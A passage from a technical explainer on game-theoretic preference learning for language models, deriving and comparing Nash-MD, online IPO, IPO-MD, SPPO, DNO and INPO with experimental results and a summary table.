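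| Response | Current policy | Reference policy | Square root of product | Whole-response mixture | Token-by-token mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ac | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| Ad | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| Bc | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Bd | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

The whole-response mixture starts with B 37.5% of the time, and the token-by-token mixture 50% of the time. A geometric mixture gives little weight to anything to which either model assigns a low probability, and after B, each continuation has a low probability under one of the models. The token-by-token mixture chooses the first token without taking these continuations into account. After B, the square roots for c and d are 0.3 each, and the token-by-token mixture rescales them to add up to 1, so their low total doesn't make B less likely.

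In a long response, this can happen at every token. If the weights at each of 100 positions add up to 0.98 before rescaling, the product of those sums is about 0.13. The token-by-token method makes this response about 7.5 times as likely as it should be, relative to a response on which the models agree throughout. Munos and colleagues left the analysis of this difference for future work.

### Nash-MD as a policy gradient

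The practical algorithm is called Nash-MD-PG, where PG stands for policy gradient. Each step draws a prompt, a response y from the current policy and a response y′ from the token-by-token mixture. The preference model compares the two, and the policy's parameters move in the direction

∇log π(y) · [P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y)/μ(y))].

The first factor is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of y fastest. The bracket determines whether the update moves in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. Suppose y wins with probability 0.7 and is e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely under the current policy as under the reference policy. With τ = 0.008, the bracket is 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.12, so y becomes more likely.

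Subtracting 1/2 does not change the average update, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over responses from π, but it does reduce noise. Without it, and ignoring the penalty, every sampled response would become more likely, even those that usually lose, and only averaging over many samples would correct this. PPO usually trains a second network to estimate a baseline, but a constant is enough here because any policy wins half the time against itself.

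If people can judge responses as soon as the policy produces them, their verdicts (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) can replace P(y ≻ y′). This avoids the errors of a learned preference model, but training has to wait for the judges at every step.

The weight β determines the opponent. At β = 0, the opponent is the current policy, so the algorithm is plain self-play. At β = 1, it is the reference policy, and the algorithm trains toward the best response to that fixed opponent. Munos and colleagues did not expect either extreme to converge reliably to the equilibrium. With β = 1, the best response to the reference policy may itself be easy to beat. Their doubts about self-play now look weaker, given later proofs that it converges in the regularised game.

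Nash-EMA-PG, loosely based on fictitious play, uses the same gradient, but its opponent is the weight-averaged model described earlier. At an averaging rate of 0.999, the opponent reflects roughly the last 1,000 updates, and at 0.9995 roughly the last 2,000.

### Where practice departs from the theorem

The convergence theorem for Nash-MD does not cover Nash-MD-PG, which differs from it in several ways:

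| | Theorem | Nash-MD-PG |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A separate probability for each response | A neural network with shared parameters |
| Opponent | Whole-response mixture | Token-by-token mixture |
| Weight on the reference | ητ, which shrinks towards zero | β, which stays fixed and has its own setting |
| Each update | Solves a mirror descent problem exactly | Takes one gradient step |
| KL penalty | Distance from the mixture | Distance from the reference policy |
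| Win rates | Exact | Estimates from sampled pairs and a learned preference model |

The change of penalty matters least. The mixture combines the current policy with the reference policy. The current policy's divergence from itself is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and only the reference contributes. For a single gradient step, penalizing divergence from the mixture therefore pulls the policy in the same direction as penalizing divergence from the reference.

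The fixed weight β has a more lasting effect. As with constant-step Nash-MD, the mixture settles at the equilibrium of a game whose penalty is τ/(1−β) instead of τ, and the policy becomes the best reply to that mixture. The penalty is 14% stronger at β = 0.125 and four times as strong at β = 0.75.

Even with a perfect implementation, the theorem's guarantee would be weak at the settings Munos and colleagues used. With τ = 0.008 and 10,000 updates, the upper bound on the KL divergence from equilibrium is 12.5.

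### The 2023 summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested these methods in 2023 on summaries of Reddit posts. The policies were T5X-L models with about 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The preference model was a T5X-XL with 3 billion parameters, and the RLHF baseline used a reward model of the same size. Each method started from the same fine-tuned model, which also served as the reference policy, and trained for 10,000 steps. PaLM 2 Large, then one of Google's strongest language models, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies, for a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

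| β | Win rate against the reference policy | Win rate against the RLHF baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (best response) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The policy trained with β = 0.125 won 59.8% of comparisons with the RLHF baseline and also beat every other policy in the experiment. Self-play was level with the baseline, and best response lost to it heavily. The latest Nash-EMA-PG policies, one for each of the two averaging rates, won 47% and 32% of comparisons with the baseline.

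The win rate changes unevenly with β, falling from 60% to 52% and then rising to 56%. These changes are larger than the judge's sampling error, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the advantage at β = 0.125.

The best-response policy was trained specifically to beat the reference policy, yet it did worse against it than any other trained policy. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which a policy exploits flaws in the preference model. But the best-response policy also had the lowest score against the reference policy on the regularised payoff it was supposed to maximise, 0.933 compared with 0.986 for β = 0.125. A true best response would have had the highest score, so training evidently had not found it. One possible reason is that once the policy wins nearly every comparison against a weak opponent, those comparisons provide little information,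 because the preference model barely distinguishes good summaries from very good ones.

The policies may also have learned the preference model's quirks. Against the RLHF baseline, self-play scored 0.741 on the regularised payoff, but PaLM 2 preferred its summaries only 48.9% of the time. For β = 0.125, the figures were 0.769 and 59.8%. The regularised payoff includes the KL penalties, which may account for some of the gap between the payoff and PaLM 2's preference rate.

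Munos and colleagues warn against treating these results as a ranking, because they aimed to show that the approach works on a language model, "not to show the superiority of a method over another one". The preference model used for Nash learning was slightly more accurate than the reward model used for RLHF. All the Nash methods also used the same training parameters, which may have suited some better than others.

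### How online IPO becomes self-play

IPO, an alternative to DPO, normally trains on a fixed set of comparisons and involves no game. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proved that IPO becomes self-play when the comparisons come from the current policy. In online IPO, the policy generates both responses, the preference model compares them, and the policy takes a step on the usual IPO loss.

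The derivation is short. For two responses, let

h = log[π(y)/μ(y)] − log[π(y′)/μ(y′)].

This measures how much more training has favoured y than y′. IPO pushes h towards 1/(2τ) if y wins and towards −1/(2τ) if y′ wins. Averaged over the two outcomes, the loss is

P(y ≻ y′) · (h − 1/(2τ))² + P(y′ ≻ y) · (h + 1/(2τ))² = [h − (P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2)/τ]² + a constant.

IPO therefore fits h to the margin of victory divided by τ, and with two responses the fit can be exact. In the earlier example, where 90% of people prefer y, τ = 0.25 and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the resulting odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of y, as in the regularised game.

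If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no policy can meet all three targets, because the targets are all positive but the three values of h always add up to zero. IPO can only fit them approximately, and it gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The data set fixes these weights in offline IPO, but in online IPO they depend on the policy itself, which is how the opponent affects the result.

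To find where online IPO settles, take the gradient of the loss while treating the sampled responses as fixed. Swapping y and y′ leaves the average unchanged, so the contributions of the two responses can be combined. Averaging over y′ then turns P(y ≻ y′) into the win rate P(y ≻ π), and any constant term disappears because ∇log π(y) averages to zero. The result is

gradient = −(4/τ) · E{ ∇log π(y) · [P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y)/μ(y))] }, with y drawn from π.

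Training moves against the gradient, so apart from the factor 4/τ, the average update is that of Nash-MD-PG at β = 0. If the policy can set each response's probability separately, the updates stop only when the bracket is the same for every response, which means

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

This is the equilibrium condition of the regularised game. The argument identifies the fixed point of online IPO but does not prove that the algorithm converges to it. Later work studied convergence.

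Individual updates still differ, because self-play adjusts only the probability of y, while online IPO raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other. Calandriello and colleagues expect adjusting both to reduce noise. If self-play's update also includes the opponent's penalty, adjusting both cannot add noise, because the IPO update is then the average of two self-play updates, one for each way of assigning the two responses to the players.

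Online DPO has a different solution. In the two-response example, it settles where σ(τ · h) = 0.9, which gives odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, instead of 5 to 1. Calandriello and colleagues show that with two responses, online DPO and the regularised game have the same solution only if people are evenly split.

### IPO-MD

Calandriello and colleagues also combined the IPO loss with Nash-MD's geometric mixture. Their method, IPO-MD, draws both responses from the mixture instead of the current policy. At β = 0 it is online IPO, and at β = 1 it learns only from the reference policy's responses. For any β in between, it has the same fixed point as Nash-MD-PG, where the policy is the best reply to the mixture.

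To reach that point, Nash-MD-PG learns from responses that the current policy produced, while IPO-MD learns from responses that the current policy might rarely give. The paper's formula for the average IPO-MD update omits a term because it treats the mixture's normalising constant as fixed, although the constant changes with the policy. The shared resting point does not depend on that formula, because for any fixed source of responses, the IPO loss is smallest when the policy is the best reply to that source, and in IPO-MD the source is the mixture. In practice, IPO-MD also mixes token by token, so the correspondence is approximate.

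### Experiments with online IPO and IPO-MD

Calandriello and colleagues compared six methods for training models to summarise news articles, using the same model sizes as the 2023 experiment and again using PaLM 2 as the judge. One of the methods was SLiC, a relative of DPO that ignores a pair once the preferred response is far enough ahead. Except for the reinforcement learning baseline, which used a reward model, all the methods learned from the same kind of preference model on newly generated responses. They ran each method three times and compared every run of one method with every run of another on 2,000 articles. The table shows how often the method in the row beat the one in the column.

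| Method | Online IPO | IPO-MD | Nash-MD-PG | RL baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | – | 51.5% | 62.1% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 48.5% | – | 60.8% | 77.8% |
| Online DPO | 39.2% | 40.0% | 52.0% | 72.7% |
| Online SLiC | 39.2% | 40.6% | 52.1% | 72.8% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 37.9% | 39.2% | – | 72.9% |

Online IPO and IPO-MD both clearly beat the other methods, but the difference between them was too small to detect given a standard deviation of 2.4 points across runs. The mixture therefore added nothing measurable at the best settings, although it usually helped at a lower learning rate. This fits the theory, in which the KL penalty stops the circling even without the mixture.

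The wide margins over the RL baseline are partly an artefact of how the researchers chose the models. They fixed the baseline after 10,000 steps, choosing the version that did best against the starting model. For the other methods, they chose the version from up to 30,000 steps that did best against this baseline.

The average updates of online IPO and Nash-MD-PG are so closely related that something else must explain online IPO's lead. Its updates may be less noisy, or the difference may come from tuning. Online IPO used τ = 1, while Nash-MD-PG used τ = 0.008, which is outside the paper's stated search range of 0.1 to 10. The two methods therefore had very different target equilibria.

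The value τ = 1 is puzzling. At the exact equilibrium for that penalty, the odds between any two responses differ from those of the reference policy by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Such a policy could beat the reference policy no more than about three quarters of the time, so a 79% win rate against a strong RL baseline would be surprising. Either training stopped far from the equilibrium, or the software scaled the penalty differently from the formula.

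Calandriello and colleagues conclude that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash policy than the other methods. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because a Nash policy must do at least as well as every possible opponent, and they tested these policies against five opponents, none of which had been trained to exploit them.

### Availability in open-source software

Developers can run Nash-MD using Hugging Face's *TRL*, a widely used open-source library for training language models, which included an experimental Nash-MD trainer in mid-2026. The trainer mixes logits token by token, as Munos and colleagues did, and Calandriello helped contribute the code. The example in an earlier Hugging Face guide, *Nash-MD Trainer*, trains a 500-million-parameter model in about three hours on eight GPUs.

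TRL lists no separate trainer for online IPO or IPO-MD. The closest is an online DPO trainer, which is also experimental and collects comparisons of newly generated responses. Replacing its DPO loss with the IPO loss gives online IPO.

Users of the software may not get the main benefit of Nash learning. The earlier guide uses a model that compares pairs of responses, but the example in Hugging Face's 2026 *Paper Index* gives the Nash-MD trainer a reward model that scores responses one at a time. Preferences derived from such scores cannot form a cycle, so a developer who follows that example runs the game-solving algorithm on preferences that a single score already describes.

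## How do SPPO, Direct Nash Optimization and INPO turn the game into a training loss?

SPPO, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) and INPO train the policy to match numerical targets on a fixed batch of responses, without reinforcement learning. This makes them about as simple to run as DPO. In each round of training, developers sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy π_t, have a preference model or another judge compare them, and train a copy of π_t on the results. The trained copy becomes π_{t+1}, and the next round uses new prompts. The SPPO and DNO experiments typically ran for three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each.

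SPPO and DNO both try to reproduce the multiplicative weights update. Taking logarithms of that update gives

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z,

where Z is the average of exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) over responses y from π_t. If the right-hand side were known, a developer could train π until its log-ratio to π_t matched it. The win rate P(y ≻ π_t) is easy to estimate by comparing y with a few other responses from π_t. The normaliser Z is harder, because it covers every possible response to the prompt and changes with each prompt and each round.

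Sampling can estimate Z too, but Wu and colleagues point out that this requires a second set of responses, each compared with the first set. The estimate is also poor when the steps are large. At η = 1,000, a response with a win rate just 0.01 higher counts e^10, or about 22,000, times as much in the average, so the result depends on rare responses that a small sample misses.

SPO uses reinforcement learning, which doesn't require computing Z. But the usual objective is an average over responses from the policy being trained, so the developer has to generate new responses as the policy changes. Matching log-ratios, by contrast, works on a batch of responses collected in advance.

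The example below uses two responses to the same prompt, with win rates of 0.8 and 0.3 against π_t. With η = 1, the exact update raises the log-odds of the first over the second by 0.5. The change in each response's own probability depends on Z.

### SPPO replaces log Z with a constant

SPPO sets log Z to η/2 for every prompt. Its loss is the average, over responses y from π_t, of

[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η · (P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]²,

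where P̂ is the estimated win rate. In the example, the targets are 0.3 and −0.2, so the first response should become 1.35 times as likely and the second 0.82 times as likely. A response that wins exactly half the time should keep its probability.

To justify the constant, Wu and colleagues assume that a single coin toss decides the winner of each pair of responses. As the number of responses grows, each one beats about half of the others, so every win rate approaches 1/2 and log Z approaches η/2. But the constant is exactly right only when every win rate is 1/2, and in that case the exact update changes nothing.

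Using the constant η/2 for log Z makes little difference when the step size η is small. The bounds derived earlier for multiplicative weights put log Z between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8, so at η = 1 the constant is too low by at most 0.125. Wu and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, a strict ranking in which the higher-ranked response always wins. With many equally likely responses, log Z is log((e^η − 1)/η), which is 0.54 at η = 1.

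The constant is never too high, so the targets are never too low. A policy usually can't meet them all, because its probabilities would add up to more than one, so minimising the loss gives a compromise between them. Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely at first, and one always beats the other. At η = 1, the exact update gives the winner a probability of 62.2%, and the policy that minimises the SPPO loss gives it 61.9%. At η = 10, the figures are 99.3% and 96.2%.

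Wu and colleagues used η = 1,000 in their experiments. Under a strict ranking, log Z is then about 993, not the 500 that SPPO uses, and they acknowledge that it is close to η in this case. The difference reverses the direction of many updates. For a response with a win rate of 0.8, the exact target is 800 − 993 = −193, while SPPO's is 800 − 500 = 300. The exact update would raise a response's probability only if it wins more than 99.3% of the time, whereas SPPO tries to raise it for every response that wins more than half the time.

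SPPO's targets are also often unreachable at this step size. Raising the log-probability of a 300-token response by 300 would require multiplying each token's probability by e (about 2.7) on average. Since no probability can exceed 1, this is possible only if the tokens' geometric mean probability started below 37%.

### What SPPO does at large step sizes

At η = 1,000, SPPO is better understood as a policy gradient method than as multiplicative weights. The gradient of its loss for one response is

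2 · ∇log π(y) · [log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η · (P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)].

At the start of a round, π equals π_t and the log-ratio is zero. As long as the log-ratio stays small compared with targets in the hundreds, training moves the policy in the direction ∇log π(y) · (P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2). This is the self-play policy gradient without a KL penalty, applied to a fixed batch of responses. The learning rate and the length of training determine how far the policy moves, because the log-ratio never gets near its targets. Wu and colleagues continued each round from a model that had been trained on the round's prompts once.

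Wu and colleagues draw the same connection and argue that the constant therefore doesn't need to be accurate. At the start of a round, the constant is a baseline, like the 1/2 in Nash-MD-PG, so it doesn't change the average update.

However, this argument assumes that training uses all the sampled responses, or a random selection of them. Wu and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and trained only on the best and the worst, and for such pairs the constant matters a great deal. With a constant of 993, the targets for win rates of 0.8 and 0.3 would be −193 and −693, and training would make both responses less likely. With 500, the targets are 300 and −200. The estimated win rates of the five responses average one half, so SPPO's constant nearly always gives the best response a positive target and the worst a negative one. This is a good practical reason to choose η/2, but it is separate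 from the coin-toss argument.

SPPO's win-rate estimates are rough. It compares each response with all five, including itself, and counts the self-comparison as half a win, so the estimates range only from 0.1 to 0.9. When Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from only the best and worst responses, the length-controlled win rate after three rounds was almost the same. This suggests that the ordering of the responses matters more than the exact targets.

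SPPO's convergence theorem assumes that the loss uses the true Z and is minimised exactly in every round. The duality gap of the average policy then shrinks as 1/√T with a suitable step size. The theorem doesn't cover the version with η/2. Even if it did, it would give no useful guarantee for three rounds at η = 1,000, because the earlier bound on how far a response's win rate against the average policy can exceed one half includes the term η/8, which is 125 at this step size.

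### Fixing the level as well as the difference

Wu and colleagues present SPPO's separate target for each response as its main advantage over DPO and IPO. The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the difference between two log-ratios, so training can lower the probability of both responses as long as the losing response's probability falls more. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody has judged.

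To compare the losses, suppose the preferred response is certain to win. Let a be its log-ratio divided by η, and b the same quantity for the other response. Up to a change of scale, the IPO loss is (a − b − 1)². The SPPO loss for the pair is (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)², which can be rewritten as

½ · (a − b − 1)² + ½ · (a + b)².

The first term is half the IPO loss. The second is smallest when the winner's log-probability rises by as much as the loser's falls, so SPPO adds to IPO a penalty for the two drifting in the same direction. All the information about their common level comes from the constant η/2, so how well the penalty protects against this drift depends on the choice of that constant.

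### DNO compares two responses, so Z cancels

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, eliminate Z with the same device that DPO uses. Solved for the win rate, the multiplicative weights update reads

P(y ≻ π_t) = (1/η) · log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) + (1/η) · log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when the equation for one response is subtracted from the equation for another:

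P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t) = (1/η) · [log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π_{t+1}(y′)/π_t(y′))].

The odds between every pair of responses determine a policy completely, because its probabilities must add up to one. But training covers only a few pairs per prompt, so the probabilities of both responses in a pair can still rise or fall together, which SPPO tries to prevent.

Let Δ be the difference in win rates on the left, and let D be the right-hand side with the policy in training, π, in place of π_{t+1}. DNO converts both into probabilities with the logistic function σ and minimises the cross-entropy

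−σ(Δ) · log σ(D) − σ(−Δ) · log σ(−D).

This loss is smallest when D = Δ. In the example, Δ = 0.5 and the target probability is σ(0.5) = 0.622. Once training has raised the odds of the first response over the second by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, the prediction matches the target and the pair has no further effect.

REBEL, which Gao and colleagues published in the same year, also fits differences. As Wu and colleagues describe its use with preferences, it uses a squared loss to fit the difference in log-ratios to the difference in win rates, so its target in the example is 0.5. REBEL and DNO have the same solution if the win rates are exact and the policy is sufficiently flexible.

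DNO's targets are consistent even when preferences are cyclic. Each response has one win rate against the fixed policy π_t, so the differences in win rate around any cycle of responses add up to zero, and some policy can match all of them. Within a round, the win rate behaves like an ordinary reward. The cycle reappears only between rounds, when a new π_t changes the win rates.

The responses in a training pair don't have to come from π_t, because the equation holds for any two responses. Only the win rates must be measured against π_t. A developer can therefore include responses from a stronger model. The choice of responses still affects how much data training needs. Rosset and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected squared total variation distance between the learned policy and the exact update. (Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies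 give to any set of responses.) The bound falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of pairs, but it also contains a coefficient that grows when the pairs poorly cover the responses that the two policies favour. The proof assumes that the model can represent the exact update.

### Each policy beats the last, but may still go in circles

Rosset and colleagues show that an exact update always produces a policy that beats its predecessor. The new policy is the one that maximises

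P(π ≻ π_t) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t).

The old policy scores exactly 1/2 on this objective, since it wins half the time against itself and pays no penalty. The new policy must score at least as much, so

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + (1/η) · KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

They call this monotonic improvement and offer it as a reason not to worry that DNO's equilibrium guarantee covers only the average policy. But the result compares only consecutive policies, and policies can cycle even when each one beats the one before it. In the earlier example, where A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, the first update from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) produces a policy that wins 51% of comparisons with the starting policy. Each later policy also beats the one before it, but after 20 updates the policy wins only 43% of comparisons with the starting policy.

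Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that the result doesn't imply that benchmark scores rise in every round or that the trained model will overtake a fixed teacher.

### Why the practical version of DNO needs rescaling

The cross-entropy loss requires accurate win rates, which Rosset and colleagues considered unrealistic to obtain. Their practical algorithm, DNO-Prct, keeps only pairs in which one response is clearly better, treats that response as certain to win, and trains with the DPO loss, using π_t as the reference policy. This amounts to replacing the target σ(Δ) with 1.

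Taken literally, the replacement cannot be accurate, because win rates lie between 0 and 1, so Δ is at most 1 and σ(Δ) is at most about 0.73. Even if one response beat everything and the other lost to everything, DNO's target would be only 73%.

Rosset and colleagues avoid this ceiling by multiplying both Δ and D by a constant c. The loss is still smallest when D = Δ, so the target policy stays the same, but the target probability becomes σ(c · Δ). With c = 10, it rises from 62.2% to 99.3% for the example pair, but it is only 73% for a pair whose win rates differ by 0.1. Developers could increase c until the target probability was also close to 100% for pairs with small differences, but the theorem requires more data as c grows. Discarding those pairs lets them keep c moderate.

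The rescaled loss multiplies the log-ratios by c/η, which plays the same role as the penalty strength in DPO. Rosset and colleagues set this coefficient to 0.1 or 0.05. If c is 10, a coefficient of 0.1 means a step size of η = 100, and the exact update would multiply the odds in the example by e^50. As with SPPO, no real round of training completes the update that the theory describes.

A target of 100% also brings back the weakness of DPO described at the beginning. No finite change in the odds can reach that target, so DNO-Prct lacks DNO's built-in stopping point. Rosset and colleagues make at most one pass over the new pairs in each round to prevent overfitting.

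The two losses also weight pairs differently. At the start of a round, the predicted probability is 50% for every pair, and the strength of the update is proportional to the distance between that probability and the target. For the example pair, the distance is 0.122 under the original DNO loss and 0.5 under the DPO loss. As Tsai and colleagues point out, the initial DPO weight is the same for every pair, so once a pair has passed the filter, the size of its margin has no direct effect on the first update.

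### From win rates to ratings

Rosset and colleagues measured margins in rating points rather than win rates. For each prompt, they sampled five responses from the current policy, added one from GPT-4-Turbo, and had GPT-4-Turbo rate all six side by side on a six-point scale. They trained on a pair only if the preferred response scored at least 5 and the other scored at least 2 points less. A gap of 1 point was enough if the preferred response came from the model in training. They also reused some pairs from earlier rounds to keep the model from returning to old mistakes.

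Tsai and colleagues object that a large gap on such a scale is not necessarily a large gap in win rate. When they raised the minimum gap from 1 to 5 points, the number of training pairs fell from about 149,000 to 1,800, but the length-controlled win rate changed by at most 2.4 points. They ran each setting once and capped the number of training steps, so the test can't show that margins are irrelevant, but it gives little support to the idea that a particular margin makes the approximation work. As a more direct test, they suggest varying the coefficient in the loss while keeping the margin fixed.

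The ratings also remove cycles within each set of six responses, since six numbers can always be ranked consistently. Rosset and colleagues describe the judge as a best-effort general preference model because it sees the candidates together, and a response's rating can depend on the other responses in the set. But the training pairs for any one prompt look the same as if a reward model had scored the responses.

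Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that DNO-Prct is a form of repeated DPO, and suggest that with careful design it could approach a Nash policy. Tsai and colleagues conclude that DNO-Prct doesn't inherit DNO's guarantees. The simulations of cyclic preferences described earlier support Tsai and colleagues' view, because repeated DPO jumped from one nearly deterministic policy to another, but those simulations did not include DNO-Prct's filtering or its teacher.

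### INPO keeps the original reference policy in the loss

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, apply the pairwise approach to the regularised game. Their method, INPO, approximates online mirror descent, whose exact update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

For two responses, let

h(y, y′) = log[π(y)/π(y′)] − ητ · log[μ(y)/μ(y′)] − (1−ητ) · log[π_t(y)/π_t(y′)].

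This compares the odds under the policy in training with a weighted average, in log-odds, of those under the reference policy and the current policy. The normaliser cancels again, and the exact update satisfies

h(y, y′) = η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)]

for every pair. In the example, h should therefore be 0.5, the same number as for DNO. The anchor changes what that number means for the policy. Suppose the reference policy gives both responses the same probability, the current policy already favours the first by 3 to 1, and τ = 1/3. DNO then raises the odds to 4.9 to 1. INPO first pulls the old odds part of the way back towards even, and ends at 3.4 to 1.

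One could fit h to the difference in win rates with a squared loss, as REBEL does without the anchor. INPO goes further and removes the win rates from the loss. It draws two responses from π_t, asks which is better, and minimises the average of

[h(y_w, y_l) − η/2]²,

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other. The target is η/2 for every pair, whether the winner was far better or just lucky.

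### Why one label per pair is enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that this loss and the one with exact win rates differ only by a constant, so the same policy minimizes both. Averaging over many pairs recovers the win rates, which the individual labels don't contain.

Write p(y) for the win rate P(y ≻ π_t), and let

f(y) = log π(y) − ητ · log μ(y) − (1−ητ) · log π_t(y),

so that h(y, y′) = f(y) − f(y′). If y wins, the label asks for h = η/2, and if y′ wins, for h = −η/2. Averaging the squared loss over the two outcomes gives

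h² − η · h · [2P(y ≻ y′) − 1] + a constant.

The loss with exact win rates expands to

h² − 2η · h · [p(y) − p(y′)] + terms that do not depend on π.

The h² terms are identical, so we only need to show that h · [2P(y ≻ y′) − 1] and 2h · [p(y) − p(y′)] have the same average when y and y′ are independent draws from π_t.

For the first expression, antisymmetry allows the product to be split into

f(y) · [2P(y ≻ y′) − 1] + f(y′) · [2P(y′ ≻ y) − 1].

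In the first part, averaging over y′ turns P(y ≻ y′) into the win rate p(y). In the second, averaging over y turns P(y′ ≻ y) into p(y′). Both responses have the same distribution, so the two parts have equal averages, and their sum is

4 · E[f(y) · (p(y) − 1/2)].

The second expression multiplies out to

2 · [f(y)p(y) + f(y′)p(y′) − f(y)p(y′) − f(y′)p(y)].

The first two products have the same average, E[f(y)p(y)]. In the last two, the factors are independent, and win rates against π_t average 1/2, so each product averages E[f(y)]/2. The total is again 4 · E[f(y) · (p(y) − 1/2)], which completes the proof.

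The cycle shows how this works. Suppose the current policy again gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with η = 1 and no anchor (τ = 0). The labels ask for h(A, B), h(B, C) and h(C, A) to equal 0.5, but as with online IPO, no policy can meet all three targets. The squared loss settles on a compromise that weights the three pairs in proportion to 0.15, 0.06 and 0.10, the products of their probabilities. The result is

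h(A, B) = 0.20, h(B, C) = −0.25, h(C, A) = 0.05.

These are exactly the differences between the win rates of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.60, though the fit didn't require calculating those rates. The fit lowers the odds of B against C even though B always beats C, because C has a higher win rate against the policy as a whole.

This works only if both responses come from π_t. If they came from another policy, the same averaging would produce win rates against that policy, so INPO can't mix in a teacher's responses, as DNO can, without changing the game. INPO also needs more pairs to average out the noise, because individual labels give targets of 0.5 or −0.5, while the exact target in the example is 0.5.

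INPO includes two earlier methods as special cases. With τ = 0, the reference policy drops out and INPO becomes repeated IPO with π_t as the reference, which amounts to multiplicative weights. With ητ = 1, π_t drops out of h, and the loss becomes the ordinary IPO loss with target 1/(2τ). Each round then moves all the way to the best reply to π_t, while intermediate values of ητ move the policy only part of the way.

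### INPO in practice

INPO's proof requires each training pair to be two random draws from π_t, but the experiments used selected pairs. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and ran a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst, which took 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to test every pair. They trained on these two responses only if the supposed best won their direct comparison. With pairs selected this way, a constant target of η/2 no longer reproduces the win rates on average.

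For a selected pair, the target is exact if the win rates differ by 0.5, as they do in the example. If all responses followed a strict ranking, the best and worst of eight would have average win rates of 8/9 and 1/9, and the exact target would be about 0.78η. The policy would then take a smaller step than intended, which seems harmless. With cyclic preferences, the winner can also depend on the order of the matches, and the effect on the update is harder to predict.

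Zhang and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game if each round performs the exact update and the step sizes shrink suitably. If the log-ratios to μ stay bounded, their bound on the KL divergence after T rounds is proportional to 1/(τ²T). Their experiments, however, used a constant step size of η = 200 and τ = 1/600. At that τ, the bound after three rounds is more than two million.

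At these settings ητ is 1/3, so the original reference policy has a third of the weight in h, similar to what the theorem prescribes for early rounds. Removing the anchor lowered scores on the main benchmarks slightly, by about one point on two of them. The anchor may therefore help, but so small a difference after three rounds is weak evidence that it helps by preventing cycles.

### The main methods compared

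The guarantees in the table apply to idealised versions of the methods with exact updates, except where the table describes only a fixed point. Throughout, μ is the fixed reference policy and π_t is the current policy.

| Method | Game solved | Opponent | Anchor | Loss or update | Data needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Original | π_t | None in the game | Reinforcement learning with win rates as rewards | Several responses from π_t, all compared with each other | Average policy converges as 1/√T |
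| Nash-MD | Regularised | Geometric mixture of π_t and μ | μ | Mirror descent; policy gradient in practice | One response from π_t and one from the mixture, compared | Latest policy converges as 1/(τ²T) |
| Online IPO | Regularised | π_t | μ | Squared loss on a difference in log-ratios, target 1/(2τ) | Two responses from π_t and one label | Equilibrium is the fixed point |
| IPO-MD | Regularised, with a stronger effective penalty | Geometric mixture of π_t and μ | μ | Same as online IPO | Two responses from the mixture and one label | Same fixed point as practical Nash-MD |
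| SPPO | Original | π_t | π_t | Squared loss on each response's log-ratio | Estimated win rates of responses from π_t | Average policy converges as 1/√T if the loss uses the true Z |
| DNO | Original | π_t | π_t | Cross-entropy on a difference in log-ratios | Win rates against π_t, for pairs from any source | Average policy converges; each policy beats the last |
| DNO-Prct | Original, approximately | π_t, plus a teacher's response | π_t | DPO loss | Rated responses, filtered for large margins | None |
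| INPO | Regularised | π_t | π_t and μ | Squared loss on h, target η/2 | Two responses from π_t and one label | Latest policy converges as 1/(τ²T) |

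## Can training reach the equilibrium of the original game, and how fast?

Nash-MD, online IPO and INPO are designed to find the equilibrium of the regularised game. Some other policy can usually beat that equilibrium policy more than half the time, so keeping the KL penalty means giving up the guarantee that defines a Nash policy of the original game. The penalty may still be worth keeping when the preference model makes mistakes.

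### How much the penalty costs

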